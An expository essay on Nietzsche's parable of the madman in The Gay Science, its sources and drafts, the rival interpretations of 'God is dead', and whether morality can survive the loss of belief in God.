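# Nietzsche's Parable of the Madman: "God Is Dead" and the Collapse of Values

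## The parable and its place in Nietzsche's work

"God is dead" is a phrase of the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900). Most readers know it from section 125 of *The Gay Science* (1882), a story of about a page in which a madman runs into a market place and tells the people there that God is dead and that they killed him. Nietzsche meant that the Christian God had become unbelievable, with consequences for the values built on that belief. The phrase is a metaphor for this change in European culture, not a claim that a being who once existed has died.

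Nietzsche was thirty-seven when the book came out. The son of a Lutheran minister, he had become professor of classical philology, the study of Greek and Latin texts, at Basel at twenty-four. Poor health forced him to resign in 1879. Anderson (2017), in *Friedrich Nietzsche*, notes that this freed him to write in the style that suited him, and that he published a book almost every year afterwards. He had first tried that style in *Human, All-too-human* (1878), which consists of short numbered paragraphs and aphorisms. An aphorism is a short, self-contained remark, often a single sentence, that makes a point without giving the reasoning. For example, in section 126, right after the madman's story, Nietzsche writes that people take mystical explanations for deep when they are not even superficial. Readers of a book like this have to work out how one section bears on the next, which is a large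 part of what makes section 125 difficult.

The 1882 edition of the book has four parts, which Nietzsche calls books, and no subtitle. For the 1887 edition he added a fifth book, a preface, an appendix of songs and the subtitle *la gaya scienza*. The *Stellenkommentar*, a German line-by-line commentary, connects the subtitle with the troubadours, the medieval poet-singers of southern France, whose art Nietzsche had in mind from the start. He complained that scholars had missed the allusion and objected to the word "science". The fifth book opens with section 343, where he explains in plain prose what "God is dead" means. Readers in 1882 had only the story and the sections around it to interpret the phrase.

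### The story

Nietzsche titled the section "The madman" (*Der tolle Mensch*). "Parable" is a later label, used for example by the Internet Modern History Sourcebook, an online teaching collection that prints the section by itself as Nietzsche's *Parable of the Madman*. The narrator relates, as hearsay, that a man lit a lantern on a bright morning, ran to the market place and kept shouting that he was looking for God.

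The lantern comes from an anecdote about Diogenes of Sinope, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC who lived in deliberate poverty. According to his ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, he lit a lamp in daylight and said he was looking for a human being, mocking the bystanders by implying that none of them counted as one. Nietzsche had already adapted the anecdote in *The Wanderer and His Shadow* (1880), where he remarked that one must find the lantern before looking for the human being. In section 125 he has the man with the lantern look for God instead, and makes the crowd laugh at him.

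The madman's listeners laugh because many of them do not believe in God. They ask whether God has got lost like a child, or is hiding, or is afraid of them, or has emigrated. Their disbelief matters, because Nietzsche would presumably have sent the madman to believers if he had wanted to argue for atheism. These listeners already accept atheism, and the madman never disputes it, but he disagrees with them about how much has happened.

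The madman jumps into their midst and says, "We have killed him—you and I." He asks how they could have done it, but nobody answers. He then lists impossible feats: drinking up the sea, wiping away the horizon with a sponge, and unchaining the earth from its sun. Christian writers had long compared God to the sea. In a medieval legend, Augustine meets a boy trying to empty the sea with a spoon, a task as hopeless as understanding the Trinity. The madman speaks as if the sea has already been emptied.

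The horizon is easier to understand from a notebook entry of 1881, where Nietzsche describes it as the fixed line to which all other lines and measures had referred, and by which the architects of life had built. In this image, God is what people took their bearings from. Nietzsche originally followed the horizon with a question about whether our houses would still stand without this line, but in the proofs he replaced it with the earth and the sun. The change improved the passage by giving a cause to the falling, the cold and the deepening night, which were already in his draft. An earth without its sun has no orbit, so the madman can ask whether there is "still any up or down". It also has no daylight, so he can ask whether people must now light lanterns in the morning. His behaviour at the start looked insane to the crowd, but it makes sense if he thought the sun had gone.

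The speech then turns from lost bearings to guilt. Gravediggers are at work and the corpse smells, for gods decompose too. The holiest thing the world possessed has bled to death under "our knives", and the madman asks what water could clean the killers and what festivals of atonement they will have to invent. He then asks whether the deed was too great for them, and whether they must become gods themselves simply to appear worthy of it. Nobody answers. In a notebook version, Nietzsche had asked whether the murderer must become the mightiest and holiest poet, which would have made the remedy artistic. The printed question is broader and vaguer. The madman also sounds proud when he adds that everyone born afterwards will belong to a higher history than any before.

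The listeners, no longer laughing, stare at the madman in silence. He throws his lantern to the ground, and it breaks and goes out. "I have come too early," he says. The event is still on its way, he explains, just as thunder and starlight take time to arrive. It is further from these people than the most distant stars, although they did it themselves. The astronomy was common knowledge by then. In his popular handbook, which had reached its sixth edition by 1867, Johann Heinrich Mädler told readers that light from the remotest stars was still travelling and would reach only their distant descendants.

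The narrator has also heard that on the same day the madman forced his way into several churches and sang a *requiem aeternam deo*. The Catholic mass for the dead opens with a prayer that God grant the departed eternal rest, which the madman changes into a prayer for God's own eternal rest. Whenever people led him out and demanded an explanation, he asked what churches are now if not the tombs of God.

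### The sections around it

Walter Kaufmann translated *The Gay Science* in 1974, and the collection German History in Documents and Images prints several consecutive sections of his translation under the title *Friedrich Nietzsche Pronounces "God is Dead"*. Kaufmann complains in his notes that most of those who made much of the phrase ignored the other places where Nietzsche uses it. The first is section 108, which opens the third book. Nietzsche writes that after the Buddha died, people showed his shadow in a cave for centuries. God is dead, he continues, but there may be caves for thousands of years in which people show God's shadow, and "we still have to vanquish his shadow, too."

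Nietzsche found the shadow in books on Buddhism. Carl Friedrich Koeppen's history of the religion tells of a Chinese pilgrim who saw it in a cave. The shadow vanished when someone brought in fire to burn incense, and it returned when the fire was put out. In a note of 1881 Nietzsche applied this to God, who lives on wherever people revere, hope or fear, although nobody now believes in him. In another note he wrote that the shadow of God is also called metaphysics. The shadow therefore includes, besides churchgoing, habits of thought that outlast the belief they depended on, and people with these habits may consider themselves free of religion.

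Section 109 gives examples, largely from cosmology. Nietzsche warns against thinking of the universe as a living being or as a machine, since a machine has a purpose and the universe has none. He also warns against speaking of laws in nature, because a law needs somebody who commands and somebody who obeys. He rejects even the word "accident," which has meaning only beside a world of purposes. He considers the order we see around us a local exception and the whole chaos, meaning that it lacks arrangement and beauty, though not necessity. He then asks when all these shadows of God will cease to darken our minds. By this standard, a scientist who disbelieves in God but talks of nature's laws has not yet given up one of these shadows.

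The next sections turn to knowledge and then to morality. In section 115 Nietzsche lists four errors that have educated humanity, among them the habit of inventing tables of values and taking each for eternal, and he says that removing their effects would also remove "human dignity." In section 121 he says that nobody could now endure life without believing in bodies and in causes and effects, but that this does not prove those beliefs true, because the conditions of life might include error. Both remarks prepare for the madman by showing how much can depend on a false belief.

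Section 122 comes closest to answering the madman's question of how the killing was done. Nietzsche argues there that Christianity taught people to doubt their own virtue so well that they now feel superior to ancient moralists such as Seneca when they read them. Eventually they applied the same doubt to sin, grace and sanctification, and now they feel superior to Christian books too. The German History editors instead point to rationalism and the natural sciences. Both contributed, but section 122 suggests Nietzsche thought believers had learned the decisive suspicion from their own religion.

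In section 124, immediately before the madman appears, "we" have put to sea and destroyed the land behind us. The ocean is infinite, and homesickness will be terrible because there is no longer any land. A few lines later, someone in the crowd jokingly asks whether God has gone on a voyage, in the same German words section 124 uses for "gone to sea" (*zu Schiff gegangen*). If section 124 is right, the unbelievers are themselves on the voyage they are mocking, but readers who come to section 125 by itself miss the echo.

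### The other tellings and the draft

Nietzsche also told the story of God's death in other ways. In *Reinterpreting Modern Culture*, Van Tongeren (1999) groups section 125 with two other passages as presentations of the same message.

The earlier parable is section 84 of *The Wanderer and His Shadow*. One morning, prisoners enter their yard and find the warder missing. One of them announces that he is the warder's son and can save his fellows, but only those who believe him. Then a latecomer brings word that the warder has suddenly died. The son repeats that he will free everyone who believes in him, as surely as his father still lives. The others shrug and walk away. No one has killed the warder, and his death doesn't distress the prisoners. Nietzsche is attacking the Christian promise of salvation, which depends on a father who is no longer there.

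The later telling opens *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), whose hero comes down from ten years alone on a mountain to teach. In the forest he meets an old hermit who has given up on people and loves God. Zarathustra spares him the news, which would hurt him, and wonders only after they part how the old man can have failed to hear "that God is dead". The hermit differs from the market-place crowd in section 125, who do not believe in God and have heard the news but still do not take it in. Of the three tellings, only section 125 includes the accusation of murder. Nietzsche returned to it in the fourth part of *Zarathustra*, where the "ugliest man" has killed God because he could not bear a witness who saw everything.

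Zarathustra was the parable's original speaker, as writers on it often report. In a draft of autumn 1881, very close to the printed text, he lights the lantern, faces the laughter and says that he has come too early. By the fair copy, Nietzsche had retitled the section and given the speech to the madman. He did not explain the change. One plausible reason is that he was saving Zarathustra for section 342, which closes the first edition and introduces him to the public. The draft could be read as evidence that the madman speaks for Nietzsche, but the replacement of a sage with a lunatic could equally suggest that Nietzsche wanted some distance from the speech.

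### The phrase before Nietzsche

The phrase "God is dead" predates Nietzsche, though neither Johann Rist nor the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel used it to describe a loss of faith. In the seventeenth century Rist wrote a Lutheran hymn for Good Friday, *O Traurigkeit, o Herzeleid*, in which the congregation laments that God himself is dead. He meant Christ's death on the cross, and his singers knew that the resurrection would follow. In 1802 Hegel called "God himself is dead" the feeling on which the religion of modern times rests. He treated that feeling as a stage through which thought must pass, a "speculative Good Friday" with a resurrection to follow. Later, in his lectures on religion, he read the hymn as an acknowledgement that finitude and weakness belong to God's own nature.

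The novelist Jean Paul imagined a world without God before Nietzsche did, though he meant it as a warning. In a dream vision of the 1790s, the dead Christ reports that he has searched the heavens, looked into the abyss and called for his father, and that there is no God. The empty space and missing sun are so like the madman's that many scholars think Nietzsche borrowed from him. But Jean Paul's narrator wakes up and weeps for joy that he can worship again. Heinrich Heine, writing in 1834 about Kant's attack on the proofs of God's existence, joked that the sad news of God's death might need some centuries to spread, which anticipates the madman's "I have come too early". In *The Philosophy of Redemption* (1876), Philipp Mainländer made God's death a metaphysical claim, which he meant fairly literally. He held that a single divine unity existed before the world and shattered itself into the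 many things that now exist, so that God's death was the life of the world.

The madman's "God remains dead" rules out the resurrection that Rist and Hegel counted on, and the madman has no dream to wake from. The contrast with Mainländer is a little less clear. Mainländer's God kills himself before human beings exist, while Nietzsche places the death in recent European history and blames people for it. Yet in a note of autumn 1881, Zarathustra falls silent after his speech and then wonders, as if dreaming, whether God killed himself and "we" were only his hands, an idea Nietzsche left out of the book.

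## What the madman means: the competing readings

Nearly everyone who writes on section 125 agrees that Nietzsche was not trying to disprove God's existence. They disagree about what people have lost, and about whether the madman's distress is also Nietzsche's.

### Unbelief that changes nothing

On the most common reading, Nietzsche's target is the crowd, who have dropped God and expect the rest of life to go on as before. Kaufmann did much to make this the standard view in English. In his 1950 book on Nietzsche, he took "God is dead" as a diagnosis of European civilisation and thought that Nietzsche was picturing himself in the madman. On this account, a general madness would follow once people noticed what they had lost. *On the communication of mood in Nietzsche's Gay Science* (Saarinen, 2020) reports that many later scholars share the central point, that Nietzsche broke with the nineteenth-century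 critics who traced religion to human beings and assumed that everything else could stay. *The Guiding Thread of Modernity* (Messerschmidt, 2022) notes that Ludwig Feuerbach, for instance, kept the ideals that Christians had called divine and made them human.

This reading makes good sense of the unbelieving audience and of the madman's remark "I have come too early". His listeners already disbelieve in God, so what they have yet to understand must be something that follows from unbelief.

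This reading fits other parts of the story less well. Nobody in section 125 mentions morality, and the crowd never says that it expects to keep its values. Nietzsche spelled out the collapse of European morality only in section 343, five years later, although readers in 1882 could have partly inferred it from the sections on God's shadow. Saarinen argues that the passage strictly implies only that denying God's existence is not enough, and that scholars who call the crowd "Enlightenment atheists" are adding to the text. The murder is also hard to explain on this reading, because people can overlook the consequences of a belief without being murderers.

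In *The Madman in the Crowd*, Buckner argues that the people in the crowd share the madman's disorientation and laugh to keep it at a distance. Nonsense is not funny in itself, he says, and sober people would have turned away. These people instead take up the madman's question and work themselves into a frenzy under cover of a joke. Buckner thinks the laughter also gives them a moment of fellowship that they otherwise lack in a thoroughly rationalised society. This reading explains why the madman says "you and I" to people who think they have nothing in common with him.

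The best evidence for Buckner's view is probably the silence after the speech, since people who had heard only nonsense would have gone on laughing. He has less support for saying that the crowd violently casts the madman out, and for connecting this with the crowds that sustained twentieth-century demagogues. Nobody in the market place touches the madman. People do lead him out of churches, but Nietzsche gives no sign that they are the same people.

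### How much "God" covers

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) thought the crowd had missed something much larger than the fate of Christian morality. In *The Word of Nietzsche*, an essay he published in 1950, he reads "God is dead" as the name of a movement that runs through the whole of Western history. He does not treat it as one atheist's opinion, which anyone could refute by pointing to the many people who still go to church.

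Heidegger grants that Nietzsche means the Christian God, but he holds that in Nietzsche's thinking the name also stands for the suprasensory world, the realm of ideals that philosophers since Plato had considered truer than the world of the senses. People took their goals and standards from that realm, while the changeable world around them counted as merely apparent. "The suprasensory world is without effective power. It bestows no life," Heidegger writes, and he takes the madman to be announcing this. The reading suits the images of the sun and the horizon, which are about light and measure more than about a person who has died. It suits the line he singles out even better, the question whether we are straying "as through an infinite nothing", because without the suprasensory world people have nothing left to hold on to or steer by.

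Heidegger's reading also explains why replacing God with something else would not help. In *Quid Sit Deus?*, a close study of Heidegger's essay, Parra (2024) describes how conscience, reason, historical progress and earthly happiness have taken the place of God and the church. On Heidegger's account, a person who stops believing in God and starts believing in progress has kept the old arrangement and put something new at the top.

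Nietzsche's remedy was a revaluation of values, in which people judge the inherited values afresh and replace them. Heidegger thinks this completes nihilism instead of ending it. He starts from Nietzsche's account of a value as a point of view that a living thing needs to preserve itself and grow. Living things seek both because they are will to power, a constant striving for more mastery than they already have. A life that only preserves itself is in decline. The will to power had posited the old highest values too, but nobody knew it. After the revaluation, people set values knowingly, as conditions of their own growth.

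The difficulty is that truth, goodness and God then count only for what they contribute to the will that posits them. Nothing outside that will can bind it, as the suprasensory world once did. The new values take that world's place, and no one asks the older question of what it is for anything to be at all, which Heidegger calls the question of Being.

Plato ranked the suprasensory above the sensory, and Nietzsche reversed this order. Heidegger also argues that such a reversal, as a mere countermovement, stays "held fast" in what it opposes, like everything "anti". In the opening pages, which another translation prints under the title *Nietzsche's Word*, he adds that the reversal undoes itself. If the suprasensory is only a product of the sensory, the contrast between them disappears, and calling the remaining world "sensory" no longer means anything.

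Nietzsche had seen this himself. In *Twilight of the Idols*, which he wrote in 1888, he says that in abolishing the true world we have also abolished the apparent one. This is hard to call a mere reversal, since he gives up the distinction between the two. Parra objects on the separate ground that Nietzsche treats the difference between being and becoming as one of degree, while Plato treats it as one of kind.

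The argument about values is stronger, because it would hold even if Nietzsche had escaped Plato's ranking. But it relies on notes that editors published after his death as *The Will to Power*, and Nietzsche first published the idea of the will to power in *Zarathustra*, after the parable. The argument concerns his philosophy as a whole. The madman proposes no new values. He does ask whether people must become gods, which resembles the self-assertion that worries Heidegger, but he leaves it as a question.

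*The Gay Science* supports a narrower reading of "God" than Heidegger's. In section 343, Nietzsche explains "God is dead" as meaning that belief in the Christian God has become unbelievable. Much of what Heidegger includes under "God" appears in the book as God's shadow, which Nietzsche still wants to vanquish. The suprasensory world has therefore outlived God and still has power over people.

Section 151 makes Heidegger's equation even harder to defend. Nietzsche writes there that people who have long lived under religious ideas feel an emptiness when those ideas collapse, and that out of this feeling grows another world, this time a "metaphysical" one. So the death of God can revive metaphysics, at least for a while. Heidegger has better support in the fifth book, added in 1887, where Nietzsche traces the Christian faith in truth back to Plato. By then Nietzsche was closer to Heidegger's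 equation than when he wrote the madman's speech.

### Belief, desire and longing for God

The American philosopher Robert Pippin thinks the loss has more to do with desire than with belief. In *Nietzsche, Psychology, and First Philosophy* (2010), he treats nihilism as a condition in which people no longer long for anything enough to give themselves to it, which better arguments would not cure. In an interview that Bi (2024) published as *Transcript for Robert Pippin Interview*, he says Nietzsche regards most modern commitments as "surface commitments". People commit themselves to a family and then divorce, or to work that exhausts them and makes a profit for somebody else. Some are still religious, but the world around them does not reflect how important religion is in their lives. When Bi describes nihilism through his own loss of enthusiasm for his company, Pippin answers that it cannot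 be understood as a private matter, since it depends on what a society offers people to care about.

The parable fits this account in one important respect. The madman and his listeners agree that there is no God to find, but only he cares. He is looking for God, while they only joke about where God might have gone.

One objection to Pippin is that the madman's images concern direction and measure. He asks whether there is still an up or down, but never whether anything is still worth wanting. The crowd doesn't seem to lack desires either. Pippin could reply that nobody can want something wholeheartedly without some sense of where they are going. In the interview, he himself starts from a collapse of confidence that people could discover the truth and live by shared values. He and Kaufmann then differ largely in emphasis. Both think a belief has been lost, but on Pippin's view new beliefs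 would not by themselves restore the attachment.

If the madman is the one person in the market place who still longs for something, he may be longing for God, and Nietzsche may have been too. The philosopher Karl Jaspers described Nietzsche's atheism as a search for God that perhaps no longer understood itself. Saarinen discusses this view at length, along with a more detailed version by the German scholar Edith Düsing, who believes that Nietzsche repressed the longing until it broke through together with his madness. Düsing finds both pain and exultation in the speech, which she explains by saying that the madman is glad to be rid of God the judge but misses the God of love. This reading makes more use of the cry "I seek God" and the requiem in the churches than any other.

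Saarinen replies that if the longing was unconscious, nothing Nietzsche wrote could count against the claim. That is fair, but the claim could still be true even if nobody can test it. The book gives better grounds for doubt. In section 132 Nietzsche says that taste now decides against Christianity, "no longer our reasons". He does not sound like someone who longs for a faith that his intellect forbids. In section 151 he describes the metaphysical need as an after-effect of religion, which suggests that it can fade. Düsing may still be right about the madman, whose guilt and wish for cleansing do look religious, but her argument is weakest when she extends it to Nietzsche.

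Other interpreters start from the question whether "we" must become gods. Lou von Salomé, who knew Nietzsche well in 1882, thought the loss of God had devastated him and left him no way out except to become a god himself. Zarathustra does say that if there were gods, he could not bear not to be one. But in the same speech he warns his listeners against wanting what they have no power to create. When Nietzsche imagines something godlike in *The Gay Science*, he describes a feeling, not divine powers. Section 300 describes the self-sufficiency of a god, and section 337 describes a happiness so full that it gives itself away like the evening sun.

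Julian Young, a philosopher and biographer of Nietzsche, thinks Nietzsche is calling for a new pantheistic religion. He reads *The Gay Science* as a book about the cultural health of a whole people. The madman's festivals and sacred games fit this view, since communities hold festivals. But these are festivals of atonement, and Nietzsche probably did not want to found a religion on guilt. Section 143 also suggests that he did not want a shared faith. There he praises polytheism for making room for many ideals, and attacks monotheism for assuming one standard human being with one standard God.

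In *Ecce Homo*, his last book, Nietzsche wrote that there was nothing of the founder of a religion in him and that he wanted no "believers". Messerschmidt points out that Nietzsche wrote this immediately after prophesying the deepest crisis the earth has seen. He suggests that Heidegger's remark about countermovements may apply here too, and that Nietzsche stays entangled in religion because he opposes it so strongly. That seems right about Nietzsche's manner of writing, but a writer can sound like a prophet without wanting to found a religion.

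### Whether the madman speaks for Nietzsche

Kaufmann, Jaspers and Düsing treat the madman as Nietzsche's mouthpiece. Pippin argues that the madman's response cannot be Nietzsche's own position, and Saarinen agrees, reminding readers that even the narrator is a fictional character. Messerschmidt does not equate the madman with Nietzsche, but he hears Nietzsche's own manner in the way the madman announces an event whose meaning people will grasp only later.

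The dispute is easier to resolve if we consider the madman's claims separately, because Nietzsche makes some of them elsewhere without a fictional speaker. He announces that God is dead in section 108, well before the madman appears. In section 343 he writes that the event is too great and too distant for even the news of it to have reached most people. Messerschmidt notes that this agrees with the parable, although scholars sometimes contrast the two sections. The madman therefore does speak for Nietzsche about the size of the event and the slowness of the news.

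Unlike the madman, Nietzsche never confesses guilt for a murder or asks for atonement when he speaks for himself in the book. A notebook entry of 1881 suggests how he thought about this guilt. In it he predicts that people will yet feel they have killed the mightiest and holiest thing the world possessed, and that this will be an immense new feeling. The madman seems to be the first person to have it, which would also explain why a madman suited the speech better than Zarathustra.

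The question about becoming gods falls somewhere in between. Nietzsche was attracted to a godlike state, as section 300 shows, but the madman wants to become a god to appear worthy of having killed God.

### Grief or cheerfulness

If the guilt belongs to the madman, the passage may be less solemn than it looks. Bambach (2010), in *Nietzsche's Madman Parable*, reads it as satire in the manner of Diogenes, the "Socrates gone mad". Diogenes was the model for the Cynics, who mocked convention in the name of nature. In Bambach's view, Nietzsche turns this mockery against Christian and Platonic metaphysics and wants people to embrace nature as the place where human beings create and value things. The lantern in daylight and the disturbances in churches fit this reading, but the speech fits less well. Diogenes controlled his joke and wanted nothing from the bystanders, whereas the madman asks how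 "we" are to comfort ourselves and then breaks his lantern.

Saarinen's account also covers the speech. He argues that a playful, joyful mood unifies *The Gay Science*, and that section 125 would clash with the rest if it were Nietzsche's own lament. He therefore reads the section as a test. In section 124, the voyagers must find out whether they can bear an open sea without homesickness. In section 125, readers find out whether the death of God drives them to despair or gives them a greater sense of freedom. In section 341, a demon tells readers that they must live the same life again and again, and the narrator asks how they would respond. This fits van Tongeren's advice that readers of Nietzsche should consider themselves part of his subject matter.

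On this reading the madman is a warning. He understands how much has happened, but a sense of loss affects everything he says about the future. The crowd is not in the mood to see God's death as an opportunity. Saarinen suggests that they might have laughed heartily at the whole performance if they had been joyful scientists.

The idea of a test helps explain why the passage has provoked so many incompatible readings, but the argument from mood is weaker. Saarinen rejects attempts to unify the book by theme because too many aphorisms do not fit. The same objection applies to a unifying mood, and section 125 is the obvious exception, since it can be frightening even if the book is cheerful. If laughter is the right response, it is also odd that Nietzsche gave it to people who had understood so little. Saarinen can answer that theirs was the wrong kind of laughter, since they were no longer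 laughing after the speech.

Saarinen is more convincing when he argues that not everyone has to grieve. Düsing follows the scholar Reinhard Gasser, who compared the madman's state to melancholia in Freud's sense, a destructive despair that, unlike ordinary grief, does not pass on its own. She allows for other reactions, including a slow recovery through revaluation, but places them all within the same melancholy. Saarinen counters with the psychologist George Bonanno's finding that many people, perhaps most, get through the death of someone close without serious disruption, and that laughter can be part of how they cope. This undermines the assumption that people who are not devastated have failed to notice their loss, though research on bereavement cannot show what Nietzsche meant, and Saarinen does not claim that it can.

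Nietzsche himself treats the loss as real but still expects to gain from it. In section 285, a voice lists what a person without God must give up, including prayer, worship and any final place of rest. Nietzsche does not dispute the list, but answers with the image of a lake that one day refused to flow away, built a dam where it used to drain, and has been rising ever since. He suggests that human beings may also rise when they no longer flow out into a god.

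Section 343 contains both moods. Nietzsche foresees a long period of collapse and terror, yet he and his fellow "free spirits", people who have broken with inherited convictions, feel as if a new dawn were shining on them and the sea lay open again. He also wonders whether they are cheerful only because they are still under the influence of the event's first consequences, so he is not certain that the mood will last. Few people share it. He writes in section 347 that most people in old Europe still need Christianity, and he gives them no reason to welcome the news. He had set a condition even for the few in a note from the autumn of 1881, writing that unless "we" turn God's death into a great renunciation and a continual victory over ourselves, we shall have to bear the loss.

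## Whether morality falls when belief in God goes

Nietzsche predicts in section 343 that "our entire European morality" must collapse along with belief in God, but he doesn't argue for this there. His reasons are scattered through other passages, most of which he wrote in 1887 and 1888.

### Nietzsche's argument

Nietzsche gives the main reason in *The Twilight of the Idols*, in a short attack on the novelist George Eliot, who had lost her Christian faith as a young woman but kept a strict sense of duty. He treats her as typical of the English, who get rid of God and then hold on to Christian morality all the more tightly. He objects that Christianity is a system, and that nothing vital is left without its central belief. Christians assume that human beings cannot know what is good or bad for them and that God alone knows. Their morality is therefore a command, and it "stands or falls with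 the belief in God". In his view, English moralists who think they know good and evil by intuition have absorbed Christian values so thoroughly that they no longer notice where they got them.

Nietzsche thought that honest people could no longer believe in God, even if morality depended on that belief. In section 357 he writes that Christian morality defeated the Christian God. Confession had trained believers to examine their consciences strictly, and scholars later examined evidence just as strictly. Eventually it seemed dishonest to treat nature as proof of God's goodness or one's own experiences as providence. Nietzsche calls this unconditional demand for truth the will to truth. He quoted the passage in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) and added that Christianity's own morality had destroyed it as dogma, and that it must now perish as morality too.

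His argument, assembled from these passages, has six steps:

1. European morality grew up on belief in the Christian God and became one with it.
2. This morality has its authority as the command of a God who knows what is good for people when they cannot know it themselves.
3. Anyone who gives up belief in God gives up that authority, and with it the right to the morality.
4. Christian morality demanded truthfulness, and truthful people have come to find belief in God dishonest.
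5. They cannot restore the belief just because their morality needs it.
6. European morality must therefore lose its authority, and the demand for truth must eventually lose its authority too.

The last step probably goes further than most unbelievers expect, because it questions the value they place on truth. In section 344 Nietzsche asks why people should refuse to deceive themselves. Usefulness can't be the reason, he argues, because false beliefs are often useful and true ones dangerous. He concludes that the refusal is a moral commitment and traces it to the old faith that truth is divine. Atheist scientists who put truth above everything else therefore still depend on that faith. When they honestly ask what justifies honesty, they are applying the will to truth to itself.

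The argument depends most on the claim that Christian morality is a command about matters people could not work out alone. Many Christians have thought that people could work out some of it. Paul wrote that gentiles who lack the law have it written in their hearts, and Thomas Aquinas thought that reason could discover the basic principles of right conduct. Both still held that God was the author of the law, so Nietzsche could say that it loses its authority when belief in God goes. But if people could always discover for themselves what the law requires, unbelievers have more to build on than Nietzsche allows.

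### Nihilism in the notebooks

Nietzsche called the outcome nihilism. In a note that editors printed in *The Will to Power*, he defines it as the condition in which "the highest values are losing their value" and the question "to what purpose?" has no answer. He developed the idea most fully in notes dated 10 June 1887 and headed "Lenzer Heide", a place in the Swiss Alps. In *Nietzsche's Lenzer Heide Notes on European Nihilism*, Ferrer (2020) translates these notes as a sequence, which the editors of *The Will to Power* had broken up.

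The notes begin with what people had gained from the Christian moral view of the world. It gave them absolute worth, although they were small and had come about by chance. It gave suffering a meaning and let them believe that they knew absolute values. It also kept them from despising themselves and despairing of life, so Nietzsche calls morality the great antidote to nihilism. But people had also learned truthfulness from morality, and they eventually noticed how far their moral beliefs had served their own needs. They now recognise these as needs for untruth, yet still depend on them to find life bearable. As a result, they can't value what they know and no longer let themselves value what they would like to believe.

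Bernard Reginster, in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), finds two kinds of nihilism in these writings, disorientation and despair. In disorientation, people think that no values have authority, because values need objective backing and there is none. Hussain (2012), in *Metaethics and Nihilism in Reginster's The Affirmation of Life*, points out that philosophers now call this sort of view an error theory, because it implies that our value judgements rest on a mistake. Despair is the conviction that the highest values cannot be realised, and that it would therefore be better if the world did not exist. People who despair also believe that there is no other world in which those values could be realised, as the Denver Journal's review, *The Affirmation of Life*, explains.

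Reginster considers despair the more important kind of nihilism for Nietzsche. It is hard to suffer from both despair and disorientation at once, at least over the same values. A person who despairs because the world will never be just must still believe in justice, because if justice had lost its authority, its absence would be no reason to condemn the world. Section 343 seems to describe disorientation, since the values themselves lose their support. George Eliot's position leads more naturally to despair, because she keeps Christian values but has given up the heaven that was supposed to fulfil them.

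The philosopher Ken Gemes objected that Reginster had made nihilism too intellectual, according to *The Problem of Affective Nihilism in Nietzsche*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The objection seems fair about what living with nihilism is like, since people can lose their appetite for life without holding any theory about values, as Pippin also stressed. But Reginster's distinction is still useful, because anyone arguing about God and morality has to specify which beliefs fail.

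### Equal human worth

*The Death of God and the Fall of Man* (Malik, 2014) describes a widespread fear, shared by many of religion's harshest critics, that morality would collapse without Christianity. People often express this fear in a line they wrongly attribute to Dostoevsky, that without God everything is permitted. The line could mean that moral rules no longer have any justification, or that people will stop obeying them. People often mix both ideas with a third fear, that life will lose its meaning. Any one of these three claims could be true while the other two are false.

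The belief that all human beings have equal worth is a good test of whether morality falls when belief in God goes. Nietzsche says in the Lenzer Heide notes that morality gave everyone "infinite worth, metaphysical worth", and placed people in an order that had nothing to do with power or rank in this world. For a Christian, people have equal worth because God made each of them in his image and cares about them all, whatever their talents.

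Without God, people's equal worth has to rest on something about people themselves. But they differ in intelligence, strength, kindness and nearly every other trait anyone might admire. If reason gives people worth, it is unclear why those who reason better don't have more worth, or how much infants and people with severe dementia have. Nietzsche would say that unbelievers who still believe in equal worth have kept a Christian conclusion after rejecting its premise.

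Philosophers have often skipped this question. According to a review of Jeremy Waldron's *One Another's Equals* in The New York Review of Books, they have taken some form of egalitarianism for granted and mostly argued over whether to equalise well-being, resources or opportunities. Waldron wants to defend the basic equality that these debates assume. John Rawls offered one secular defence, comparing basic equality to being inside a circle. Some points are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside. In the same way, everyone with at least a minimal capacity for moral life could have the same standing, however much they differ above the minimum.

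This shows that unequal abilities are compatible with equal worth. It doesn't show why the line matters more than the differences above it, and it still leaves out some human beings. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on well-being, can more easily reply that equal suffering counts equally whoever suffers it. But then animals count too, and human beings lose their special worth. So Nietzsche is right that this belief is difficult to justify without God. That doesn't show that justifying it is impossible, and whether God would have solved the problem is a further question.

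### Other sources of authority

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question applies to people's equal worth. If God values people equally because they are equal, their worth doesn't depend on his valuing them, and it could outlast belief in him. If they are equal only because he values them equally, he could have ranked them instead, which makes their equality look arbitrary.

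Many philosophers think the Euthyphro dilemma defeats any attempt to base morality on God, because either God's commands are arbitrary or goodness is independent of him. The dilemma is a weaker objection to Nietzsche, who is describing Christian morality, not defending it, and so can agree that its commands were arbitrary. He can also accept that goodness might be independent of God and reply that Christians relied on God to tell them what was good. But that reply weakens his conclusion, because unbelievers would then have lost only a source of moral knowledge, and they could look for another.

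The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001), a Catholic, offers him better support. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she argues that philosophers should give up moral obligation and the moral "ought" if they can, because these survive from an earlier conception of ethics that most people no longer hold. She accepts the ordinary "ought", as when we say a machine ought to have oil because it will run badly without it. The moral "ought" adds a kind of verdict, as if a law bound the person. Jews and Christians believed that God gave this law. Later philosophers kept the verdict without the lawgiver, which she compares to keeping the word "criminal" after criminal courts had been abolished and forgotten.

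Pigden's *Anscombe on 'Ought'* sums up Anscombe's view of the word "ought" as "a senseless survivor from a defunct conceptual scheme". This is very close to what Nietzsche says about George Eliot. The *Euthyphro* question doesn't answer it, because Socrates asks what makes things good or pious, while Anscombe asks what makes people obliged to do them. Giving away half one's income could be good without anyone being obliged to do it.

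Anscombe and Nietzsche disagree, though, about how much of morality must be given up without belief in God. Weltman (2022), in *G. E. M. Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy"*, explains that she leaves philosophers a choice between accepting God as the basis of morality and developing another kind of ethics. She pointed to Aristotle, who could call an act unjust without calling it "morally wrong". On this view, an act can still be cruel after the commandment against cruelty has lost its force. Nietzsche questioned whether pity and selflessness are good at all, and Anscombe's argument about "ought" does not support that challenge. People can also make binding promises and agree on rules without a higher lawgiver. Anscombe thought that such agreements could not produce obligation in the full moral sense, but an unbeliever may not need that sense.

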